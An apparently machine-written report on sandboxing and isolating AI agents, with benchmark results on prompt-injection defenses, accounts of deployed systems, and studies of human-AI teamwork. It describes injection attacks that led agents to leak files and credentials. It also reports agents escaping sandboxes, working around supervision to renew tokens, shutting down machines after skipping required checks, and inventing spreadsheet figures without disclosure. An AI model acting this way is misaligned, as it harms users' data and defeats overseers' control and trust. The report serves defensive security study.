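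These figures allow a rough estimate for an hour-long coding task at Tidewell. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding tasks lasting 5 to 11 minutes and found that, once the agent had started, tools took on average 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another. At those rates, tools would take 12 to 21 minutes of the hour, and the model would take most of the rest. The estimate assumes that the agent runs 1,000 commands, opens 1,000 network connections, spends 5 minutes reading files and makes 100,000 file operations that cross the boundary. The table includes the *Kairos* monitor, which adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation it checks.

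| Isolation | Basis of the estimate | Time added to the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock, started anew for every command | 1,000 × 5 ms | 5 seconds |
| Docker, started anew for every command | 1,000 × about 260 ms | A little over 4 minutes |
| gVisor | 20% to 40% on file reading, 2 to 5 ms per connection | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Kairos | 100,000 × 1.9 ms | About 3 minutes |
| Airlock | 7% | 4 minutes |
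| Airlock with an external tamper-proof log | 11% | 6.5 minutes |

Keeping one container open for the whole hour would reduce Docker's start-up time to a fraction of a second. The time Kairos takes depends heavily on the number of file operations, which can be much higher than 100,000. One short task in an Airlock run made 236,000 file requests, which would take seven and a half minutes at 1.9 milliseconds each, although Kairos doesn't check temporary files that stay inside the sandbox.

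The estimates also depend on the models being slow. If the model in the Airlock tests had answered twice as fast, the added 5.7 seconds would have been an 11% increase instead of 7%.

Preparing the environment can take longer than any of these. In *AgentCgroup*, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time, very roughly 3 or 4 minutes. That is a serious delay for a ten-minute task, but less so for an hour's work. Some of it would remain without a container, because the agent would still have to start.

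### Keeping the reader from acting

A sandbox doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because the agent is misusing access it legitimately has. Splitting the agent between two models is one way to apply privilege separation to this problem.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. Suppose a manager at Tidewell asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, but someone has planted instructions in that email.

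1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for Bob's address from `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to send the reminder to `$VAR2`.

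An instruction in the planted text to forward every email to a stranger has no effect, because the quarantined model that reads it can't send anything. But the text might cause that model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The privileged model can't see the address, so the reminder goes to the attacker.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how the system would handle the same request.

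1. The privileged model writes the complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program gets the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. The email is untrusted, and the address is therefore untrusted too, because the program derived it from the email.
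3. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a rule. It may always fetch an email, but it may send one without asking only if the recipient is on the manager's list of trusted addresses.
4. If Bob's real address is on the list, the reminder goes out. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the manager to approve it.

The privileged model protects the plan from changes by finishing the program before anyone opens the email. The rule in step 3 protects against a false address, but somebody has to write and maintain such rules. The CaMeL team acknowledges this burden and the risk of approval fatigue.

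### Attack and task success on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is the usual test for these designs. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel, and plants an attacker's instructions in the results of the agent's tool calls. The instructions cover 35 goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Researchers count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it completes the attacker's.

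In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialist agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it.

The models in this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no security rules, so they measured only the effect of the fixed plan, not how well a rule would catch a false address for Bob.

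The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants in a database to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One database entry contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the entry as untrusted data and stick to their plans. The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and so plans the email to the outsider as well.

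Sending instructions and data separately, with the data still labeled, fixed the problem and reduced successful attacks to zero. Tidewell would face the same problem between zones, because a ticket that one zone marks as untrusted has to keep that mark in the next.

CaMeL also prevented some legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that on AssetOpsBench, another benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the two channels lowered those two models' success by less than one additional point.

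Other groups have recorded very low task success with CaMeL on AgentDojo itself. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Some of this difference may come from how each team set CaMeL up. CaMeL's plan has to handle the results of tools it hasn't used yet, so it needs descriptions of their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool.

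*SPA* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests a newer planning design in the same agent with and without checks on the flow of information. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks and none succeeded with them, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped many plans from running because the plans passed text from an untrusted tool to a more sensitive one. Many legitimate tasks need to do this, including the one about Bob.

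AgentDojo's original attacks are becoming too weak to tell defenses apart. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no defense resisted all the original cases selected for the test. New cases succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find planted instructions, 7.5% of attacks got through and the agent completed 90% of tasks. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

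The case for CaMeL over a filter is stronger when attackers can adapt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but attacks that AutoDojo generated against the defended agent succeeded 8.2% of the time. The detector also cut ordinary task success from 89.5% to 54.4%. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so rewording the planted text can't add a step to it.

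AutoDojo's attacks also worked better when users left more of the decision to the agent. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 66.7% of the banking cases where users left the most to the agent, and in 13.9% of those where users specified everything. A Tidewell engineer who tells an agent to do whatever the ticket asks leaves it more exposed to attack than one who asks it to fix late reminders.

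Some newer designs lose little useful work. Kairos checks an agent's effects at the boundary of a microVM instead of splitting the agent. *Kairos* reports that attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, while task success was 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. *Environment Steering* (2026) tests controls on where data may flow and reports a 12.7% gain in average task success on AgentDojo and a 23.7% drop in attack success. Task success may rise because an agent that avoids the planted task is more likely to finish the real one. However, one model was already nearly perfect, and the rules blocked some of its safe actions.

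| Defense and source | Attack success, without → with | Task success, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL in every agent, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0.2% | 71.7% → lower, by an amount that varies with the model |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | Not reported → 0% | Not reported → 29.9% |
| Information-flow checks, *SPA* | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| CaMeL on new cases, *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% | Not reported → 27.5% |
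| Boundary monitor, *Kairos* | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

The rows use different models and sometimes different cases, so they can't be used to rank the defenses, but they do show how much the benefit depends on the model. AgentDojo's standard attacks almost never succeed against the strongest models, so a defense has little left to prevent but still reduces the useful work they complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity, because adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

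### The cost of what an agent can't reach

Some designers openly accept the loss of useful work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent with a narrow job, such as sorting tickets into categories, may lose nothing useful. An agent that fixes bugs is harder to restrict because each test result can change what it needs next.

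*Kairos* comes closest to separating this loss from the microVM's overhead. It also tests a strict version that uses the same microVM but refuses every action the written rules can't clear. Attack success stayed about the same, but task success fell to 42.7%. The overhead of roughly 2 milliseconds per operation can't explain a 42-point drop, so nearly all of it must come from the refused actions.

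The normal version of Kairos postpones unclear decisions. Suppose the agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a change to the code. Such scripts are often useful, but this one steals keys. Kairos holds the script in a private copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a change, the script runs and tries to send a key to an outside address. The rules forbid this, so a second model or a person discards the script.

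Postponing the decision works for files, which Kairos can keep in a private copy, and for messages whose replies the agent doesn't need. If the agent needs the reply, the decision has to come before the agent sends the request. The second model can also make mistakes, and an attacker can try to manipulate it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a policy gate that approves each action once. The approval covers only the exact bytes that will run, so the agent holds no standing permissions. In a benchmark of 313 cases, the gate cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused about 11% of legitimate actions. A long task contains many actions, so even this rate could interrupt most repairs unless the agent can find another way or ask someone.

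At the earlier Tidewell prices of $3 an hour for an agent and $90 for an engineer, the 4 minutes that Airlock would add to an hour-long task would cost 20 cents. If Kairos's results carried over to such tasks, its strict version would leave 42 more tasks in every 100 unfinished than its normal version. If an engineer then needed an hour for each, the added cost would average about $38 a task. A zone that strict would still be worthwhile if 1 task in 10,000 ended in a serious failure, because Tidewell could then afford up to $493 a task. At 1 in a million, the limit would be $4.93, far less than the refusals alone would cost.

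However, AgentDojo's office and banking tasks are a weak guide to software repair. *Kairos* reports that agents under fixed-plan defenses complete almost no work on open-ended tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed plans suit programming badly because an agent has to run the code, look at the error and revise its idea of the fault.

Their alternative lets a little information through at every step. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted bug report but can't change anything. A "Safe Agent" edits the code without seeing the report and receives only short hints about what to do next. At Tidewell, the hint might be to check how the program reads time zones in old records.

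Hu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. They report that it prevented the planted attacks while keeping task success high, and that it did better than both undefended agents and stricter ways of splitting agents. Its security depends on the observation that attackers seem to need long passages to override current models. A hint is too short for that, and a detector also screens it. A short attack that worked could defeat the length limit, so this is a weaker guarantee than CaMeL's fixed plan.

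People who use sandboxes complain mostly about things they can't easily reach from inside them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, only 26 of whom currently used a sandbox. The 33 who had ever used one most often had trouble getting network connections to work, setting up their tools and logins again, and sharing files with the host. Most respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university circles, so these figures may not hold more widely.

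Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and compared it with four similar products on 23 functions related to those complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the functions, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM had 12. The comparison didn't measure speed, resistance to attack or whether agents finished more work. Prasakis was both the developer and the tester, and tried to limit bias by recording only whether each function existed.

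SideKernel is convenient partly because it relaxes its own isolation. It automatically shares the user's current folder with the agent, because people expect this from a coding agent. The agent can then edit the project without any setup, but it can also delete everything in the folder.

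## How deployed agent systems are walled off

Companies that sell agents face the same choice as SideKernel's developer, and several have published accounts of where they drew the boundary and what went wrong afterwards. The most detailed account, from Anthropic in May 2026, covers three products. Its main advice is to first limit what an agent can do, and only then work on what it tends to do.

Anthropic's figures for its own models help explain that order. On a benchmark of planted instructions, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but the rate rose to 5% or 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model approves routine commands in the user's place, and it misses about 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

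### Anthropic's three boundaries

The code-running feature of claude.ai has the tightest boundary. It runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach passwords or keys on the user's computer, and Anthropic doesn't rely on the user to judge whether commands are safe. The remaining danger is mostly to Anthropic and its other customers, since code in one session might attack the servers or another session. The work before launch was therefore mostly conventional server security.

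Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, where it needs the project's files, a shell and often the network. Within weeks of launch, users had grown tired of approving its actions, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Approval prompts fell by 84%.

Credentials are a weak point of this arrangement because developers often keep them in ordinary files, which the agent can read. Exceptions are another, because a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. A tired user's approval or persuasive planted text can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic accepts some reliance on the user here because developers can usually tell what a shell command will do by reading it.

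Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. The VM contains nothing from the host except the folder the user has chosen to share and a settings folder. The user can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders are available. Credentials stay in the host's password store, and the VM receives only a limited token for the session. The user's own login still works if that token is canceled.

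In the first version of Cowork, no component outside the VM could grant an exception. Even the agent loop, the software that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. So Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. It judged the effect on security to be minimal because the VM still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach.

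Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other software such as a database, out of the VM. They were harder to audit inside the VM and tended to break when it was updated. Some could not run there at all because they had to work with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

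Both moves seem reasonable, but the VM now isolates less than it did. The loop and the tool servers run on the user's own computer, so the VM does not contain a flaw in either.

### Leaks through permitted routes

Anthropic describes a failure in which Cowork's network rule worked as written but still let files out. Cowork's VM could send traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product can't work without. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the shared folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The rule allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

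Keeping the user's credentials out of the VM did not help, because the attacker had supplied a credential. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to do everything possible there. For example, if Tidewell lets its agents reach GitHub to download code libraries, they may also be able to upload files to any GitHub account whose key appears in a support ticket.

Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy (a program that relays traffic) that accepts only requests carrying the VM's own session token. The proxy had to go inside the VM because, from Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

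The second leak came through an Anthropic employee during a security exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed the employee a prompt and asked them to run it, in what looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeated tries of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

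That result is far from the 0.1% on the benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. Claude's defenses against planted instructions depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. The 24 of 25 figure also comes from one prompt, so it isn't an estimate of how often phishing works. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script, though it didn't test this. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

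A third group of weaknesses let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of these between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup, and those settings could run a command before the user saw the prompt about trusting the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

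Across all three products, the standard components (virtual machine software, gVisor and the system-call filters) held up, while the parts Anthropic built around them failed. Attackers have had years to test the standard components. A company like Tidewell therefore has reason to write as little of its own boundary as it can, although it will always have to write the rules about its own data.

### An agent that works on live systems

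Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent handles faults in cloud services, and its users have different levels of authority. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services available.) The agent has to work in the production system, so a sealed environment would defeat its purpose. In August 2026, after operating it for a year, Microsoft described four failures that had led to a redesign, none of which involved an attacker.

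In an early test, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of the software meant to supervise it, worked out how the login worked, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later use. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot it needed, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. In a third case, it found a password in a customer's repository, quoted it in its report and stored it in its long-term memory with a note never to use it.

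The fourth failure did the most direct damage. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The agent should have stopped when the logging service became unavailable after the third check, but it remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

In Microsoft's original design, the agent loop, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials all shared one machine. For security, Microsoft has since moved the model's code and tools into a microVM for each agent and kept the loop in a separate trusted environment. Anthropic started with everything inside the VM and reached much the same division by moving the loop out for reliability.

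The agent still has to log in to the services it repairs. Microsoft's rule is that the microVM can use credentials but can't possess them. If the agent wants to send a code change to GitHub, the process works like this:

1. The agent runs the usual command, which asks for a credential in the usual way. It receives a placeholder that is worthless by itself.
2. The request leaves the microVM through a proxy that the agent can't modify.
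3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this command, this repository and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If so, the proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential into the outgoing request. The credential never enters the microVM.

When a token expires, the agent therefore no longer has a reason or a way to collect a new one. The scheme doesn't cover secrets that turn up as ordinary data, such as the password in the customer's repository. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes those secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

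Neither measure would have prevented the wrongful shutdown, because the agent used a legitimate route and had the authority to take it. Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve any change, and forbids it to delete anything. The company considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. It is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. In the shutdown case, a working guard should have sent the decision to a person because two checks were missing. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design.

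Before the model starts to reason, the new design limits its tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking. David C favored a similar rule for untrusted text, but here it applies to colleagues. At Tidewell, a support worker who isn't allowed to restart the database couldn't get the agent to do it. Shared memory needs the same limits, or a junior user could add something to it that later affects an administrator's session.

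Microsoft reports no rates and no tests of the new design against the old one, but it discloses that it recently closed two more gaps. One let the agent carry out a blocked action by using a different tool. The other let an outside tool server expand what it offered, without notice, after Microsoft had accepted the server.

### Agents that propose and jobs that write

Another way to limit an agent is to let it read and suggest changes, but have something else make them. GitHub built this into Agentic Workflows, which run on its automation service, GitHub Actions. A normal Actions job gives everything inside it the same access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

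Suppose Tidewell used such a workflow for the late reminders. Following the process in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the repair would go through these stages:

1. A new bug report starts the workflow. Software cleans the text, for example by removing links to sites that Tidewell hasn't approved.
2. The agent starts in a container with permission to read the repository but not to change it. Other containers hold the keys to GitHub and to the AI model, and a firewall limits which addresses the agent can reach.
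3. The agent writes a fix and asks for a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into the program. The system saves this request in a file, and the repository stays as it was.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the file. They cover which kinds of change the workflow permits, how many it may make (three pull requests, say) and whether the text contains secrets.
5. A second AI agent, which also can't write to the repository, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns a pass or a fail.
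6. If the request passes, a separate job with permission for that kind of change opens the pull request.

This resembles the division between worker and monitor in OpenSSH. GitHub says the arrangement provides an audit trail and requires one extra job.

The agent's container involves a harder trade-off. Programming agents need compilers and many other tools, and some stop working if they are simply put in a container. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to much of the host's file system and hides selected parts. This keeps the tools available, but somebody has to choose correctly what to hide.

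The second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, with different instructions, so its check may repeat the first one's mistakes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that, depending on the configuration, a workflow can publish text or even merge code without human review. GitHub also doesn't try to stop covert channels of the kind Lampson described.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security got a workflow's agent, which could read private repositories, to publish private data in a public comment. Having one step propose changes and another write them couldn't prevent this by itself, because posting a comment was a permitted change. As in the Cowork leak, the data left by an approved route. In March, GitHub had said that it would add controls in the coming months based on whether data was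 public or private.

Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive whom InfoQ quotes, argued from the case that a private repository had only ever been an organizational boundary, which held as long as every reader was a human employee. Many of Tidewell's internal boundaries probably work the same way. For example, engineers know not to paste patient names into a public bug report, though no technical control prevents it.

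The five designs compare as follows:

| System | What the agent can reach | Where credentials sit | Who can widen its access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai code execution | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers, plus connected services | The user's local credentials stay on the user's computer | No command-by-command exceptions from the user |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | The developer's files, with writing limited to the project folder | Often in files on the same machine | The developer, one command at a time |
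| Claude Cowork | Shared folders and approved addresses | The host's password store, with a session token in the VM | Users and administrators, through shared folders and tools |
| Azure SRE Agent | Live cloud services, through a proxy | Outside the microVM | People who approve changes, and administrators who delegate authority |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Repository data and approved addresses | Separate containers | The workflow's author, in advance |

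### Containment against visibility

Many companies install security software on staff computers that monitors programs and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. This software treats a Cowork VM as a single program and can't inspect what happens inside it, so customers could no longer see what the agent was doing. Administrators can now retrieve event logs from Cowork, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Patient records can be uploaded in seconds, so if Tidewell retrieves Friday's log on Monday, it will learn of an upload too late to stop it.

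A monitor has the same trade-off as a log. The agent may tamper with a monitor inside the VM, but one outside can observe only what crosses the VM's boundary. A live feed out of the VM would help, but it would be another channel to secure.

GitHub records agents' activity both outside and inside their containers. Outside, the firewall records the addresses an agent contacts, the proxy in front of the model records requests to it, and the gateway to the tools records each use of a tool. Inside, GitHub records some sensitive actions, such as reading the environment variables where programs often keep keys. An investigator can compare the records, and tampering with the container's record wouldn't alter the others.

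Azure SRE Agent has an easier problem in one respect, because its most important actions happen in cloud systems that already keep logs. Microsoft says customers can see the agent's activity with their existing audit tools. On Amazon's cloud, customers can also write rules that treat requests arriving through Amazon's tool server for agents differently from direct requests. The logs are less helpful for distinguishing between agents. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026), a blog post based on a conference talk, notes that an agent and its sub-agents share one identity. A cloud log that records only that identity would show that the agent restarted a server, but not which sub-agent decided to.

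Even a complete log may show nothing wrong. Anthropic points out that when planted text steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful call the agent was allowed to make. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before the model reads them, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything. To be useful in the Cowork leak, a log would have had to record whose key the request carried as well as where it went.

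### Published designs and the systems customers run

A company's account of its own system can explain why engineers abandoned an earlier design, and it is good evidence of any failures the company admits, since the company has little reason to invent them. It doesn't prove that the current design works. To prove that, people who didn't build the system would have to attack it and publish how many attempts succeeded and how many failed. Outsiders found both the Cowork and GitHub leaks, which suggests that the companies' own reviews weren't enough.

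A customer's system may also differ from the one in Microsoft's August article, which describes a microVM whose outgoing traffic is blocked unless a rule permits it. Microsoft's product documentation lists three network modes for the agent and gives "Unrestricted" as the default. It recommends that mode only for short-term development or tests without sensitive data. The documentation is undated and may describe an earlier version, so a customer would still have to check which setting applied to its agent.

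The same is true of approvals. According to the August account, every change waits for a person, but msandbu describes customers choosing between "review" and "autonomous" modes when they set up an agent. Two companies could both use Azure SRE Agent with quite different levels of risk.

Central settings can reduce this variation within a company. *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators set the sandbox rules for its Copilot agent in JetBrains IDEs, a widely used family of programming tools. The rules cover files, the network and access to stored passwords, and administrators can verify that the rules are in force. This moves the power to grant exceptions from the developer, who wants to finish the task, to someone responsible for the whole company. Developers may also wait longer when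 a rule is wrong.

### Isolation in published source code

Source code is a useful check on these accounts because it shows which protections a product contains, whatever its maker emphasizes. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examines 70 agent projects. A harness is everything around the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls. Hu found the projects through keyword searches, earlier papers, widely discussed examples and references from one project to another, and closed the list on 23 March 2026. Most projects had at least 500 lines of code. Sixty-seven were open source, and Hu relied on other public evidence for the other three.

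Of these projects, 17% ran the agent's commands with no isolation and 45% only put them in a separate process, which offers partial protection. Another 31% used containers. The remaining 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running code inside a restricted environment with specific permissions. The classification has no category for virtual machines, so the designs of Anthropic's Cowork and Microsoft's SRE agent don't fit it.

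Records were weaker still. Hu found no audit trail of security events in 40% of the projects and only basic text logs in 35%. Another 20% kept structured records of who did what and when, and 5% had logs designed to reveal tampering. So in roughly three quarters of the projects, a reviewer investigating a bad change would have a basic text log at best.

These percentages describe projects rather than the agents people use. A small teaching project counts as much as a product with millions of users, and a company can add its own container to a project that has none. The percentages are also approximate, since no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 45%, 35% or 5%. AI agents helped read the code under human direction, and when people rechecked 15 of the projects, they initially agreed with 94% of the entries.

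Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied fewer systems in more depth in *Harness Engineering*. They chose eleven for their variety in design, maturity and market position. Four come from different large AI companies, and seven are open-source projects. Most are coding agents, though OpenClaw is a general assistant that passes programming work to other agents. The team mostly read versions from July 2026.

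| Isolation included with the product | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Operating-system sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
| A choice of separate environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Hermes belongs in the third row only if the user picks one of its separate environments, because it has no operating-system isolation when it runs commands locally.

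Large agent systems don't necessarily have sandboxes. In an earlier edition of the study, the two largest systems were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems, but the larger sample includes Hermes and OpenCode, which each have more than half a million lines of code and no sandbox of their own. Their developers put the effort into other protections. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing a disk, even in the mode that approves everything else, and planted text can't change that mode while the agent is running. OpenCode analyzes each shell command, so permitting one kind doesn't permit the rest. By default, though, it allows nearly everything inside the project folder.

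Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and that users who want isolation should add it from outside. The concern about false confidence is fair, and Anthropic's experience with its own proxy gives it some support. But this approach works only if users add the isolation. Until they do, Pi runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the person who started it.

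Reading code can establish that a sandbox exists, but not that it would withstand an attack. The code also changes quickly. Three months after the first edition, Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of its main observations. They also corrected their own mistake about how Codex expresses its rules.

Their entry for Claude Code is based on source code that circulated in March 2026, so later versions may differ. Anthropic says the sandbox blocks the network by default, but Barbaste and colleagues found that the sandbox itself was optional, which matters for the phishing exercise. If a developer had left it off, the only safeguard against a malicious prompt making Claude Code contact an outside address was approval by either the developer or the model that approves commands in the developer's place.

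## Studies of people and agents sharing work

The case for letting agents into people's files, accounts and conversations is that people and agents get more done together. Researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. Most of these trials measure productivity or accuracy and don't record leaks or damage. Evidence about safety comes mainly from company usage data, developer surveys and code review records.

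### People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

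An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, suggests why. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's finding that when the person was better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

A human reviewer can improve a weak agent's results but worsen a strong agent's. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent repairs 90 of 100 bugs correctly and an engineer reviews every repair. The engineer corrects half of the 10 bad repairs but wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 good ones, so the team finishes with 85 correct repairs, 5 fewer than the agent alone. If the agent had repaired only 60 correctly and the engineer had corrected and wrongly rejected repairs at the same rates, the team would have finished with about 73, or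 13 more than the agent alone.

In the clinical data analyzed in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone but not the model alone. A company that compares its mixed teams only with unaided staff won't learn whether the AI would do better alone. However, these results are about accuracy, and the trials didn't measure whether reviewers prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who does may be worth having even if they slightly lower the number of good repairs.

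*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also found gains from working together, with people improving by 16 to 24 percentage points when they used AI. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person, and on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, where people only received advice from the AI, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This suggests that a conversation helps more than a one-way handover, though the datasets may differ in other ways.

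*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found a large gain on programming tasks. Its 45 participants, all computer science students or recent graduates, each attempted two tasks with GitHub's Copilot agent and two without it.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks passed | Average time, with failures counted as 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 18.9% | 53 minutes |
| Agent alone | 0.7% | 60 minutes |
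| People with the agent | 31.1% | 47 minutes |

Luo and colleagues designed the tasks so that agents would fail. They kept a task template only if a baseline model passed at most 5% of its versions and other leading models at most 10%. The agent's score therefore reflects how they chose the tasks. Vague requirements, diagrams, and old code with little documentation are still realistic sources of difficulty. Tidewell's late reminders are a similar case, because the agent needs a fact that only a support worker has noticed. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may come to solve some of their tasks alone.

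*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 runs by freelance workers with 64 by agents on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The agents whose costs the team could estimate were 90% to 96% cheaper. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this. A reviewer would have had to compare the spreadsheet with the bills to catch this.

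The freelancers could use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the result. These figures come from very few people. About a quarter of the runs involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the faster group had about nine runs and the slower one about three. Wang and colleagues add that people who handed over whole tasks may have had less expertise to begin with.

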